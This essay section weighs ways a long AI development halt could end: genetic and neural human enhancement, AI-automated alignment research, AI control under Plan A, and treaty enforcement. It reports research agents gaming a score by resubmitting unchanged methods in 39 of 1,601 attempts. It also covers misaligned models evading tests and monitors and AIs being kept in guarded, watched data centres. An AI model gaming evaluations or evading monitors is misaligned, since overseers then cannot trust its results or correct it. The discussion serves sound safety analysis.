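Judgement has the advantage that it can be tested many times. A government could ask enhanced researchers to predict whether bridges, software projects and drug trials will succeed, and then check the results. If somebody makes 300 confident predictions and all of them come true, their error rate is probably below 1%, since a person with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time. But a superintelligence is very unlike a bridge, so this record would have the same weakness as an AI's good behaviour in the Before period. The record would still be some reason to believe these researchers if they said they didn't yet know how to build a superintelligence safely.

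### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only genetic method already on sale. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and can take a few cells from each embryo to read its DNA. Researchers have estimated the small effects of thousands of genetic variants from the DNA and test results of many adults. A computer adds up these effects for each embryo to produce a polygenic score, and the parents can choose the embryo with the highest score.

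*Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how quickly the market has grown. In 2021 the company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby selected by polygenic score, but it offered only health predictions. In 2025 Nucleus began predicting the IQ of embryos, and Herasight said that using its predictor to choose among five embryos would add about six IQ points. (The post discloses a conflict of interest.) Herasight's *ImputePGTA* describes a way to use the predictor through ordinary IVF clinics, by combining the parents' full genomes with results from a routine test of the embryos.

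The main obstacles are that the predictors are weak and couples have few embryos. The expected gain is a product of three numbers:

expected gain = rank advantage × spread × accuracy

The rank advantage is how many standard deviations the best of several embryos is above their average, about 1.54 for ten embryos and 2.51 for a hundred. The spread is the standard deviation of the siblings' genetic values for IQ, and the accuracy is the correlation (from 0 to 1) between those values and the predictor.

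Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom first worked out the likely effects in detail. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports that they assumed a spread of 7.5 IQ points and found that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 points on average. The formula gives the same result if prediction is perfect, since 1.54 × 7.5 × 1 is about 11.5. For the best of a hundred it gives about 19, so choosing from ten times as many embryos adds only about seven more points.

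No predictor is close to perfect. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay on the geneticists' evidence, estimates that, within families, then-current scores explained 4.9% of the variance in IQ and that scores of this type could explain at most 14%. A spread of 7.5 points implies that genes account for half of the variance in IQ, so the accuracy in the formula is the square root of twice each share, which is 0.31 for the then-current scores and 0.53 for the maximum.

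| Predictor | Accuracy | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains 4.9% of variance | 0.31 | 2.7 points | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| Explains 14% of variance | 0.53 | 4.6 points | 6.1 points | 10 points |
| Herasight's claim | 0.69 (implied) | 6 points | 7.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Perfect | 1 | 8.7 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |

Herasight's claim implies a better predictor than the essay's ceiling allows, but it could still be true. Large genetic studies tend to use short intelligence tests, which measure ability imprecisely, so a genetic score predicts the test result less well than it predicts ability. If only 60% of the variation in test results reflected real differences in ability, the 14% ceiling would become about 23%, and the accuracy 0.68. But the company's predictor would then already be almost at the ceiling, and better data could improve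 it little.

Estimates of the maximum gain have also fallen before. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, calculated from 2016 and 2017 data that choosing the best of ten embryos could add at most 9 IQ points. The essay's estimate is 6, because it uses comparisons between siblings. A genetic score can predict differences among unrelated people partly because it reflects differences between their families, such as income, which don't help in choosing between a couple's embryos. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* found in 2019 that predictions of IQ and school achievement were on average 60% weaker within families than between them. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* reported in 2025 that scores explained 12% of the variance in general ability at age 25, but that result comes from unrelated people, so it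 is weak evidence of how well the scores would work for choosing embryos.

As *Science fictions* points out, one person's IQ result typically changes by 8 points between two tests a month apart, and ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number. A small average gain can still matter at the extremes, since about five times as many people would score above 160 if everyone gained 6 points. But IVF accounts for only 2–3% of American births, and if only those children gained 6 points, the number above 160 would rise by about 10%. In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expected "significant (but likely not drastic) impacts" from embryo selection alone over fifty years, and that still seems about right.

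This falls far short of what would be needed to end the halt. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment before turning to human enhancement, compared methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He aims to create many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations, or about 105 IQ points, above average. Such a person would be born by chance about once in a trillion births, and only about 120 billion people have ever lived. No existing test can measure an IQ that high, so the figure is best read as meaning more able than anyone so far.

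### Several generations in the laboratory, and editing

Biologists could get much larger gains by repeating the selection before anyone is born. In iterated embryo selection, they would choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn these into eggs and sperm, and combine those to make new embryos. Shulman and Bostrom, quoted in *Choose the best of your virtual children*, thought each round might take six months or less. The encyclopedia entry *Iterated embryo selection* puts the theoretical gain at several standard deviations.

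If the first round added 4 points, ten rounds over five years would add fewer than 40, because the gain would shrink as selection used up the differences between the embryos. Inbreeding is another problem. Biologists could reduce it by starting with many donors, but the child would then be less closely related to each of them.

The main obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. Biologists have bred healthy mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has done this with humans. A cell carries chemical marks on its DNA that control which genes it uses, and an embryo with the wrong marks will not develop properly. Benson-Tilsen considered this the main bottleneck in 2024, and in 2026 he still listed the stem cell work as what remained to be done.

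He also hopes to skip the embryos and repeat only meiosis, the cell division that reshuffles a parent's genes to make eggs or sperm. If biologists could do this with cells that keep growing in a dish, he thinks they could raise a genome's polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months, for very roughly $100,000. He multiplies ten standard deviations by an accuracy of one third, since published scores explain over 12% of the variance in IQ, and gets a gain of 3.3 standard deviations in IQ, or 50 points.

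That 12% includes the family differences that make scores seem more predictive than they are. With the critical essay's figure of 4.9%, the same ten standard deviations would give 33 points, and with its ceiling of 14% they would give 56. Even 33 points would be a very large gain. But nobody has ever had a score ten standard deviations above average, so the calculation assumes that effects researchers measured among ordinary people keep adding up far outside that range. A gain of 50 points would also leave most of the children short of Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations. If they averaged 3.3 standard deviations above the population and varied as much as other people do, about one in 9,000 would reach it.

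Germline editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm, an embryo or a stem cell that will develop into one of these, so every cell of the child inherits the change. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, but he targeted only a single gene. A large change in IQ would probably take hundreds of edits, because each variant has only a tiny effect. Editing tools can damage DNA, and geneticists often can't tell which of several neighbouring variants causes an effect. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away". Herasight sells embryo selection, but the people working on selection and editing broadly agree with him.

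### Changing adult brains

Gene editing could also be used on adults, which would avoid the wait for edited children to grow up. Doctors would have to deliver the editing tools to billions of brain cells instead of one. Many cells would receive no edits, some would be damaged, and many of the relevant genes act in childhood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic estimate of the maximum gain was two or three standard deviations. In 2026 he still knew of no method for adults that had strong evidence behind it.

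Brain interfaces use electrodes to read signals from neurons and send signals back. Nobody knows what a computer should do with these signals to improve someone's thinking, so the *Overview* suggests instead joining different areas of one brain, or the brains of two people, and letting the neurons adapt to use the extra connections. It estimates that current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections and that a major effect within one brain would probably need more than a million. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, which surgeons can tolerate with a few thousand connections but not with a million. Linking two people might need only a hundredth as many connections, though it might not improve on conversation as much as enthusiasts hope.

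Whole-brain emulation would copy a person's brain into a computer. Researchers would scan the brain in enough detail to simulate each neuron, then speed up the simulation, copy it or try out improvements to it. Neuroscientists understand the fast processes in a neuron fairly well but know little about those that take more than about five seconds, and thinking probably depends on these slower processes. Benson-Tilsen expected in 2026 that emulation would take longer than the genetic methods.

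He also thinks emulation is far more dangerous than enhancing people. A skull limits how large an enhanced person's brain can grow, whereas a simulated brain could expand onto more computers. Researchers who only partly succeeded might create something with human-like abilities and distorted values, or learn enough about the brain to build AGI directly. A halt that permitted work on emulation could therefore lead to the dangerous AI it was meant to prevent.

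### The clock

The genetic methods have a delay that money can't remove. After biologists have developed the method, a pregnancy takes about a year including preparation, and the child needs another 20 to 25 years to become a working researcher. Only then can the research begin, with its own share of steps that have to follow one another. With invented but reasonable numbers, the total comes to between four and six decades:

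| Route | Developing the method | Pregnancy | Growing up and training | Research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children, fast | 5 years | 1 year | 22 years | 10 years | 38 years |
| Children, slow | 15 years | 1 year | 25 years | 20 years | 61 years |
| Adults, fast | 10 years | – | – | 10 years | 20 years |
| Adults, slow | 30 years | – | – | 20 years | 50 years |

If the halt began in 2027, the children's route would be complete in 2065 or 2088. ControlAI's minimum of twenty years would end in 2047, when the oldest children on the fast schedule would be 14. Anyone who relies on this route therefore has an argument for a halt of about forty years or more, which the comparisons with thermometers and the atomic bomb could not provide. But the argument holds only if today's researchers cannot solve alignment themselves.

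Only the adult methods avoid the wait for children to grow up, but they may take longer to develop. In a 2026 *FAQ* on whether AGI will arrive too soon for genetic enhancement to help, Benson-Tilsen argues that geneticists can already learn from the natural variation among billions of people, while each test of a new treatment on an adult brain might take a year. Animal tests reveal little about whether a treatment improves human thinking. Treated adults might also need years to develop new ways of thinking, so researchers could mistake a success for a failure. He says he would probably switch to adult methods if somebody funded them on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

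On the fast schedule, the first enhanced children start work after 28 years. A method for enhancing adults would produce results sooner if it took less than 28 years to develop, even if the genetic methods were ready in five. This makes adult methods worth trying, even if their development is rather slow.

Without a halt, the children's route would probably be much too slow. Benson-Tilsen accepts that it would be almost useless if AGI came within 15 years, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it will. He argues that speeding it up is valuable anyway. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that somebody builds a lethal AGI, and that enhanced people would end the danger in year 50. Ending it in year 40 instead would save humanity if the first lethal AGI would otherwise have arrived between those years, which has a probability of 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%. If the annual chance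 were 10%, the probability would be about 1%. These figures assume that the enhanced people are certain to succeed. If they had a one-in-five chance, the benefits would be about 1% and 0.2%.

The same model shows why Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt first. At a danger of 5% a year, humanity has a 14% chance of reaching year 38 and a 4% chance of reaching year 61. If a halt lowered the danger to 1% a year, the chances would be 68% and 54%. Benson-Tilsen also argues that the time gained by a pause is wasted if nobody uses it to work on a way out. On his account, reaching the way out a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

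### Whether a higher IQ brings better judgement

Geneticists select for IQ because they can measure it, but Yudkowsky and Soares want people who rarely deceive themselves. It isn't obvious that a higher IQ makes people less prone to self-deception. Isaac Newton, for example, was about as intelligent as anyone on record and spent decades on alchemy.

A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) objected that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic competence, so people enhanced through human intelligence amplification (HIA) would create more strategic problems without being any better at solving them. The commenter said that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and that almost none of them were working on the danger from AI; the mathematician Terence Tao, for example, was not. Ten years earlier, one could have explained this by saying they had never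 thought about the danger.

The argument assumes that these people are wrong to work on other things. Some of them may have considered the danger and judged it small, and others may sensibly have left it to specialists. But the commenter is right that most very intelligent people haven't reached the conclusion MIRI's plan depends on, and this should lower our confidence that even more intelligent people would.

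In the post, Benson-Tilsen compares enhanced people to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. If the child also gained an adult's self-control, little harm would follow, but strength alone would be a disaster. He adds that alignment research probably depends more than other AI research on qualities that IQ tests measure badly, such as patience and the habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas.

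His answer is to have many enhanced people. In the *FAQ* he writes that if nobody can engineer wisdom or persistence, these will have to arise by chance among the children. If one enhanced person in a hundred had the necessary judgement, and one in ten of those chose to work on alignment, a team of 50 would require 50,000 enhanced children. A secret elite programme could not produce that many, but a popular fertility treatment could, since millions of babies have already been born through IVF.

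I.Q. may also help judgement up to a point without being the same thing.

Someone who can hold a long argument in mind has more chances to notice where it fails. It is doubtful that enhancing this ability would produce people who almost never fool themselves, and nobody can check this until people of enhanced intelligence exist.

### Whether enhanced people would build dangerous AI sooner

Enhanced people might also work for AI companies. Benson-Tilsen has argued both sides of whether enhancement would reduce the risk from AI. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) applies a "reversal test", which Bostrom helped devise for arguments about enhancement. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest, so more intelligence would probably reduce the risk.

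He also argues that good outcomes depend more on ideas than bad ones do, just as surgery takes knowledge that simply cutting someone open does not. People trying to build any AGI can learn from failed attempts, but people trying to build a safe one have to get it right the first time, so they need more theory. He hopes that smarter AI researchers would understand that they were building something lethal, and that the others would find it harder to continue if most of the people clearly smarter than them told them to stop. And if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on AGI, although he later guessed that this effect would not be very large, since many AI developers want money, power or status.

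In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he collects the reasons for thinking the opposite. He doesn't believe all of them but says some worry him. The most serious is that enhanced people would speed up theoretical AI research more than almost any other work, because that research depends on hard ideas and needs only ordinary computers. Inspectors can find a data centre much more easily than a new algorithm in somebody's head. Politicians and voters, meanwhile, would take as long as ever to understand the danger and agree on rules.

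Enhanced intelligence might help alignment research less than it helps AI capabilities research. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment work is harder to divide among researchers, so it benefits mainly from a few extremely able people, while capabilities research also benefits from many who are only somewhat abler. On this view, the small gains from present embryo selection could make matters worse. He also replies to his own reversal test that laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, and a sudden change in either direction could upset them.

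Enhancing people's intelligence seems a poor substitute for a halt but much more useful during one. Suppose that solving alignment would take 40 years and building a lethal AI would take 20, and that enhanced people would double the speed of both. Without a halt, the lethal AI would arrive in 10 years and the alignment solution in 20, so everyone would still die, 10 years earlier than without enhancement. If a halt reliably kept anyone from building the AI, the same doubling would bring the solution 20 years closer. This benefit depends on the enhanced people not finding a way to build superintelligence that inspectors can't detect.

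Benson-Tilsen sometimes doubts that people who expect enhancement to increase the risk are sincere. He writes in part 1 that if they really thought society uses extra ability for bad ends, they should be spending their time finding out why. This may be fair criticism of their priorities, but they could still be right about the risk.

### Safety, consent and inequality

A genetic variant that raises IQ may also affect other traits. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* (2022) explains that selecting for one trait can change another, either because the two share genes or because one influences the other. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* mentions a genetic correlation between IQ or education and anorexia, but argues that no parent whose child got into Harvard would be upset about a slightly higher risk of anorexia. This is a good argument for selection among a couple's own embryos,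 any of which they might have had naturally, but a much weaker one for ten rounds of selection or hundreds of edits, which would produce people unlike any who have lived. Doctors would discover some side effects only as the first children grew up, so a cautious government might wait until those children were adults before allowing many more. That would add about twenty years to the 38 in the fast schedule.

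The children can't consent, as Benson-Tilsen acknowledges. He suggests that parents could also choose genes for health and sanity, which would benefit the child but wouldn't amount to consent. Parents already make many choices for their children without consent, including whether to have them. But a child created in the hope that they will save the world would carry an unusual burden. An enhanced child might prefer to become a violinist, and it would be wrong to stop them, so planners would need to raise more children than the number of researchers they needed.

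Tetsuya Ishii of Hokkaido University warns in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (2026) that selection could create false expectations, turn children into objects of their parents' wishes and stigmatise people who lack the favoured traits. He recommends that policymakers consider prohibiting polygenic selection, with a possible later exception for serious diseases that begin late in life. He doesn't weigh these concerns against the risk of extinction. But a government that followed his advice would close off the easiest part of this route, and the halt would need some other way to end.

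Enhancement could also widen existing inequalities. IVF costs about $15,000 in the United States, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, and Genomic Prediction charged $3,250 to test five embryos. Genetic tests have become far cheaper, but the price of IVF has hardly fallen in 25 years. Genetic predictors also work best for people of European ancestry, because most of the data come from them. Herasight estimated that choosing among five embryos could cut a child's risk of diabetes by 47% for a European couple and 29% for an African couple. Free IVF, which Israel already offers, would remove much of the expense, and larger genetic studies in other populations would reduce the gap in accuracy.

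Unequal access to intelligence enhancement between countries could threaten the halt. Benson-Tilsen worries that a government might rush to build AGI if it saw a rival raising enhanced people and keeping the method to itself. The government would have about twenty years to act before the rival's children were old enough to work. Governments that chose enhancement would therefore have good reason to share the methods under the same treaty that imposes the halt.

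## The objection that AI could do the research in years

Raising a generation of more capable researchers takes decades, but AI companies expect to have more capable AI within a few years. If AI systems could do alignment research and thought much faster than people, they could shorten even the work that people can't divide among themselves. Scher and colleagues note that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company has since disbanded, aimed to have AI do alignment research, and that Anthropic's alignment researchers are pursuing the same goal. The possibility that AI could do this research is probably the strongest objection to a decades-long halt, because someone can accept everything Soares wrote about serial research time and still expect a short wait.

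An AI working at thirty times human speed would finish the invented example's 24 years of serial research in less than ten months, provided people could trust its output.

Research isn't all thinking, though. Training a model for an experiment takes a certain number of days however fast the experimenter thinks, and people may have to check one step before they let the AI start the next. The total depends heavily on how much of the serial work stays at its old speed:

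| Share of the 24 years that stays slow | AI at 30 times human speed | AI at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 3 months |
| 10% | 3.1 years | 2.6 years |
| 25% | 6.6 years | 6.2 years |
| 50% | 12.4 years | 12.1 years |

If a tenth of the work stays slow, the faster AI finishes only about six months before the slower one. Even if a quarter stays slow, the wait is under seven years, so the objection holds unless experiments and checking take up a large part of the serial time.

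Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, makes an argument that relies on this kind of speed. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. But he found it plausible that a billion aligned AIs, each at the level of a human researcher and thinking at a hundred times human speed, could solve the problem in a few years. So he and MIRI disagree mainly about whether humans will have to do the research without AI, and less about how long that would take.

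### Capable enough to help, weak enough to be safe

Scher and colleagues answer the objection briefly in their draft treaty. They concede that automating the research might work if AI companies had a detailed plan for it and were much more cautious than they are now, but they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes".

Their first reply is that early AGIs may not be able to solve the alignment problems of a superintelligence quickly. More capable ones would have a better chance, but building them carries a greater risk of catastrophe from misalignment.

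An AI no cleverer than the best human researchers could still shorten the research if it did in a year what would take them thirty. But if present researchers couldn't find the missing idea at any speed, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect, then an AI that is only faster than they are won't find it either.

Scher and colleagues also doubt that people could trust early AGIs with the work. Either the AIs would already have to be aligned, and so be trying to help, or people would have to get useful work out of misaligned ones, which is the aim of a field called AI control. They think both are unlikely on their face, and that it would be hard to justify confidence in either. They don't argue the point at length, and work on control at Redwood Research and elsewhere is a reason to be less pessimistic about AIs that are only as capable as people.

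Anyone who wants to rely on AI to do the research therefore has to show that the same AI could be both capable enough to solve the hard parts and safe enough to run, and that people could tell whether its answers were right. Those who predict that alignment will take decades would have to show that no such AI is possible, and MIRI's two short replies don't show that. The more cautious case for a halt requires only a serious chance that automating the research will fail, which Kokotajlo would readily grant.

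### Answers that nobody can check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even an AI that isn't plotting against anyone could produce fatally misleading research. The paper, by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. The AIs and their human colleagues estimate how likely the next generation is to be safe. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy that generation and put it to work on its successor.

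If the AIs find no alignment method, people at least know that they have to stop. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about a convincing method with an error that nobody notices. People can check some kinds of research, such as mathematical proofs and code. But they have no clear standard for judging how well test results from a weak model apply to a strong one, and human judgement on such questions is often systematically wrong.

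Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect an AI's to be harder to catch. Developers train AIs to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones that people miss. An AI may also make mistakes that a person rarely would, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which could alert the model taking the test. Later on, AIs may use arguments that no human can follow.

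The AIs may also all make the same mistake, because they share weights and training data. Suppose that a new model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, that an aligned model always passes a test, and that a misaligned one passes 20% of the time. If the model passes five independent tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about one in 3,000. If there is also a 5% chance that all five tests share a flaw that lets any misaligned model through, the chance falls only to about one in 20. Someone who overlooked the possible shared flaw would underestimate the chance of misalignment by a factor of about 150, even if every test result was reported correctly.

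Bowkis and colleagues suggest that developers could either train AIs on research that people can check and hope that good behaviour carries over to research they can't, or break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check. Neither method is ready. The paper doesn't call for a halt, but its argument affects how long one might last, because people would have to work out how to check the AI's research, mostly at human speed, before they could safely use AI to go faster. If that took ten years, the 24 serial years would shrink to about eleven instead of one.

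### One model in two studies

In 2026 two groups tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a researcher. It did well in one study and badly in the other.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked the model to reduce ten known faults in a small language model, such as agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, stating falsehoods under pressure and obeying disguised harmful requests. Public tests for these faults already existed. For each fault, five copies of the model read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on the small model and checked how its test scores changed. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip, and the copies could continue for 48 hours.

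On a test the agents had never seen, the best-scoring method for each of the ten faults also did better than no extra training. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, and they cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had up to eight hours to design a method and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

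In another of their experiments, a model worked on a slightly stronger one, which is closer to what automated alignment would require. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released, after full alignment training, scored 72%. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, the score covered only the same ten faults, and the two models were almost equally capable.

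In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The model had no score to improve. For each question, an agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper, which researchers who had written the original then graded.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, though nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

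The agents' main weakness was judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and they responded to AI reviewers' criticism of the drafts by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Both used less than half of their budgets. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, attempted one of the two questions and failed in much the same way.

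Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Anthropic has since released stronger models. Still, these weaknesses are worrying for alignment research, where a researcher may have to notice that a whole approach is hopeless and start again.

Neither study found an agent trying to sabotage the research. Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a high score. But the reviewer that confirmed each case was itself Claude Opus 4.8, so it could easily share the agents' blind spots, the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe.

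OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the company defines this as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI reported that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. As eWeek points out, this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many people the agents could replace. Fortune (2026) reported that most users still used agents sparingly, although researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025.

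OpenAI doesn't expect its overall progress to rise as fast as these figures, and its staff still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. All the figures come from OpenAI itself, so they are weaker evidence than either study, but they fit the same pattern, in which agents carry out research well but depend on people to direct it.

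The importance of the success on ten known faults for superintelligence depends on what kind of problem alignment is. If alignment is mostly finding and patching faults, as *How Hard a Problem is Alignment* suggests, agents could soon do a large part of the work. If it depends on a missing theory, or on faults that a model hides, the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues say that agents can't work this way on faults nobody has a test for. They also expect some serious faults to appear only after an AI has worked for days, which would slow experiments and put alignment further down the table of serial years.

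The agents also stayed close to what people had already published. Of their methods for stopping models from agreeing with users' mistakes, 98% used a single training approach that built on earlier work. This is a sensible way to fix a fault, but it gives little reason to expect a new theory.

Existing agents could still shorten a halt, because MIRI's treaty would let them keep running. If a third of the 24 serial years were engineering, and agents did that part thirty times faster, the work would take a little over 16 years. Without a halt, the same agents would also speed up the race to superintelligence, where developers can measure progress more easily.

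### Ten years of managed progress

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a plan for using AI to do the research without a race. *AI 2040* recommends, rather than forecasts, a "Plan A" in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* quotes the proposal as calling for a "verified slowdown", with several companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely towards superintelligence".

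Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote a small part of the plan, describes its steps. Under the plan, the two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips and inspect each other's data centres. In the early 2030s they let companies train better models under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as capable as the best human experts and set billions of them to work on alignment.

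Plan A allows for the possibility that these AIs are misaligned. Companies keep them in guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Safety teams create some misaligned AIs, under tight control, to see what they do. The early research aims to make the AIs trustworthy enough to do the later research honestly.

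In the story, if people are very certain around 2040 that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. But in Astral Codex Ten's view, people should wait if the aligned AIs say they need until 2100 to be sure. Kokotajlo's plan likewise lets the earlier pause continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment.

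| | MIRI's halt | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What people build meanwhile | Narrow AI, and no general AI that comes close to automating AI research | General AI up to the level of the best human experts |
| Who decides when to go on | The United States and China by consensus, with any members they later admit | The United States and China, which raise the limit together |
| How it ends | Governments judge that AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | Aligned AIs receive some powers of government, then build superintelligence |
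| If alignment stays unsolved | The halt continues | The pause at expert level continues |

The plans differ most in what people would build. Plan A's billions of expert-level AIs would transform the economy long before 2040. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and governments limit economic growth to one doubling a year. If the deal then collapsed, every major power would have AIs that could help it build superintelligence. Under the plan, governments would try to reduce this danger by destroying the data centres built since the deal.

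Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and he compares it to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He prefers the plan because he considers the alternatives worse. The project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

The 15% figure is a personal judgement, but it allows a rough comparison. If a halt left a 1% chance each year that somebody built a lethal AI anyway, the total risk would reach 15% after about 16 years. Over a 38-year halt, the fast schedule for enhanced children, the annual risk would have to stay below about 0.4% to keep the total under 15%. These calculations leave out any risk when the enhanced researchers build a superintelligence.

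### Shutdown or controlled progress

Supporters of the two plans have debated them online. One defender of a halt saw little difference between them, except in what governments should aim for once they had the race under control. This defender thought that governments able to carry out all of Plan A could probably manage the two or three further steps to a shutdown. A supporter of Plan A replied that if MIRI's international body began to approve AI development again, the world would be more or less back in Plan A. Both observations seem right. Each plan needs a deal between the United States and China, inspections and a limit that governments can change, and both sides expect people to build superintelligence eventually.

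Supporters of Plan A think people can probably control AIs considerably stronger than today's and get safety research out of them, while defenders of a halt tend to think an AI able to do the hard parts of that research would already be too dangerous. The supporter in this exchange wasn't confident of success either, and would turn to human intelligence enhancement if the AIs couldn't do the work. Plan A would then become a long halt too, but it would start when far more powerful AI already existed.

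Plan A would require companies to publish how they train their models, so that outsiders could check the models' safety. One critic objected to this openness, fearing that researchers who were free to share ideas would find a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Another reader replied that Plan A tries to slow the search for better methods and steers companies towards gains from more computing power. MIRI's treaty would forbid research into better methods.

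More generally, one reader doubted that people would still have a choice about handing over power after living with millions of human-level AIs for ten years. Plan A's guards and monitors are meant to preserve that choice, but nobody has tested them on AIs as capable as the best human experts.

The order of the two plans matters because it is much harder to impose a halt later than to start with one and then raise the limit. Scher and colleagues point out that once somebody has trained a dangerous AI, governments must control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which requires more intrusive inspection. Halting first would also give researchers time to learn how to check an AI's work before depending on it.

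But the Plan A supporter mainly worried that governments or companies might abandon the agreement during a thirty-year wait. In the war games the supporter's group had run, such agreements often broke down. Someone who expects a deal to last fifty years can halt first and decide later whether to use AI researchers, but if the deal is likely to last only ten, a government that spends those years waiting may have no alignment method when the race resumes.

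## Whether a halt could hold for decades

A government that plans for a forty-year halt will gain little if the halt collapses after ten years. Scher and colleagues propose a detailed agreement meant to make a halt last. It would limit computing, chips and research, and permit force against anyone who breaks the limits.

### What each limit protects

The agreement forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total used in training measures the size of the run.) DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about three times as much. The cap is meant to stop anyone from training a more capable general model, and Scher and colleagues set it below the frontier because better methods could make such a model possible with less computation.

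By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap and published the weights of many. Governments can't recall published weights, but they can limit how much people improve these models. The agreement therefore allows at most 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model that predates it.

Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. If models of a fixed size keep getting better in these runs, the inspectors also get an early warning that somebody's methods are improving.

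The cap would be easy to break if people could own unlimited chips, so states must put every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s under monitoring at declared sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an owner who stayed within the chip limit could break the training cap only very slowly. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Tracking looks feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that the factories need.

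The research ban keeps better methods from undermining these limits. It covers research on training methods, on spreading training over many small sites, and on more efficient chips. States would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

The agreement's members could use force to protect the halt against states that ignore it. They would normally impose sanctions first, then turn to sabotage, seizure of chips or, as a last resort, air strikes on data centres. The members promise not to treat attacks that meet the agreement's conditions as aggression.

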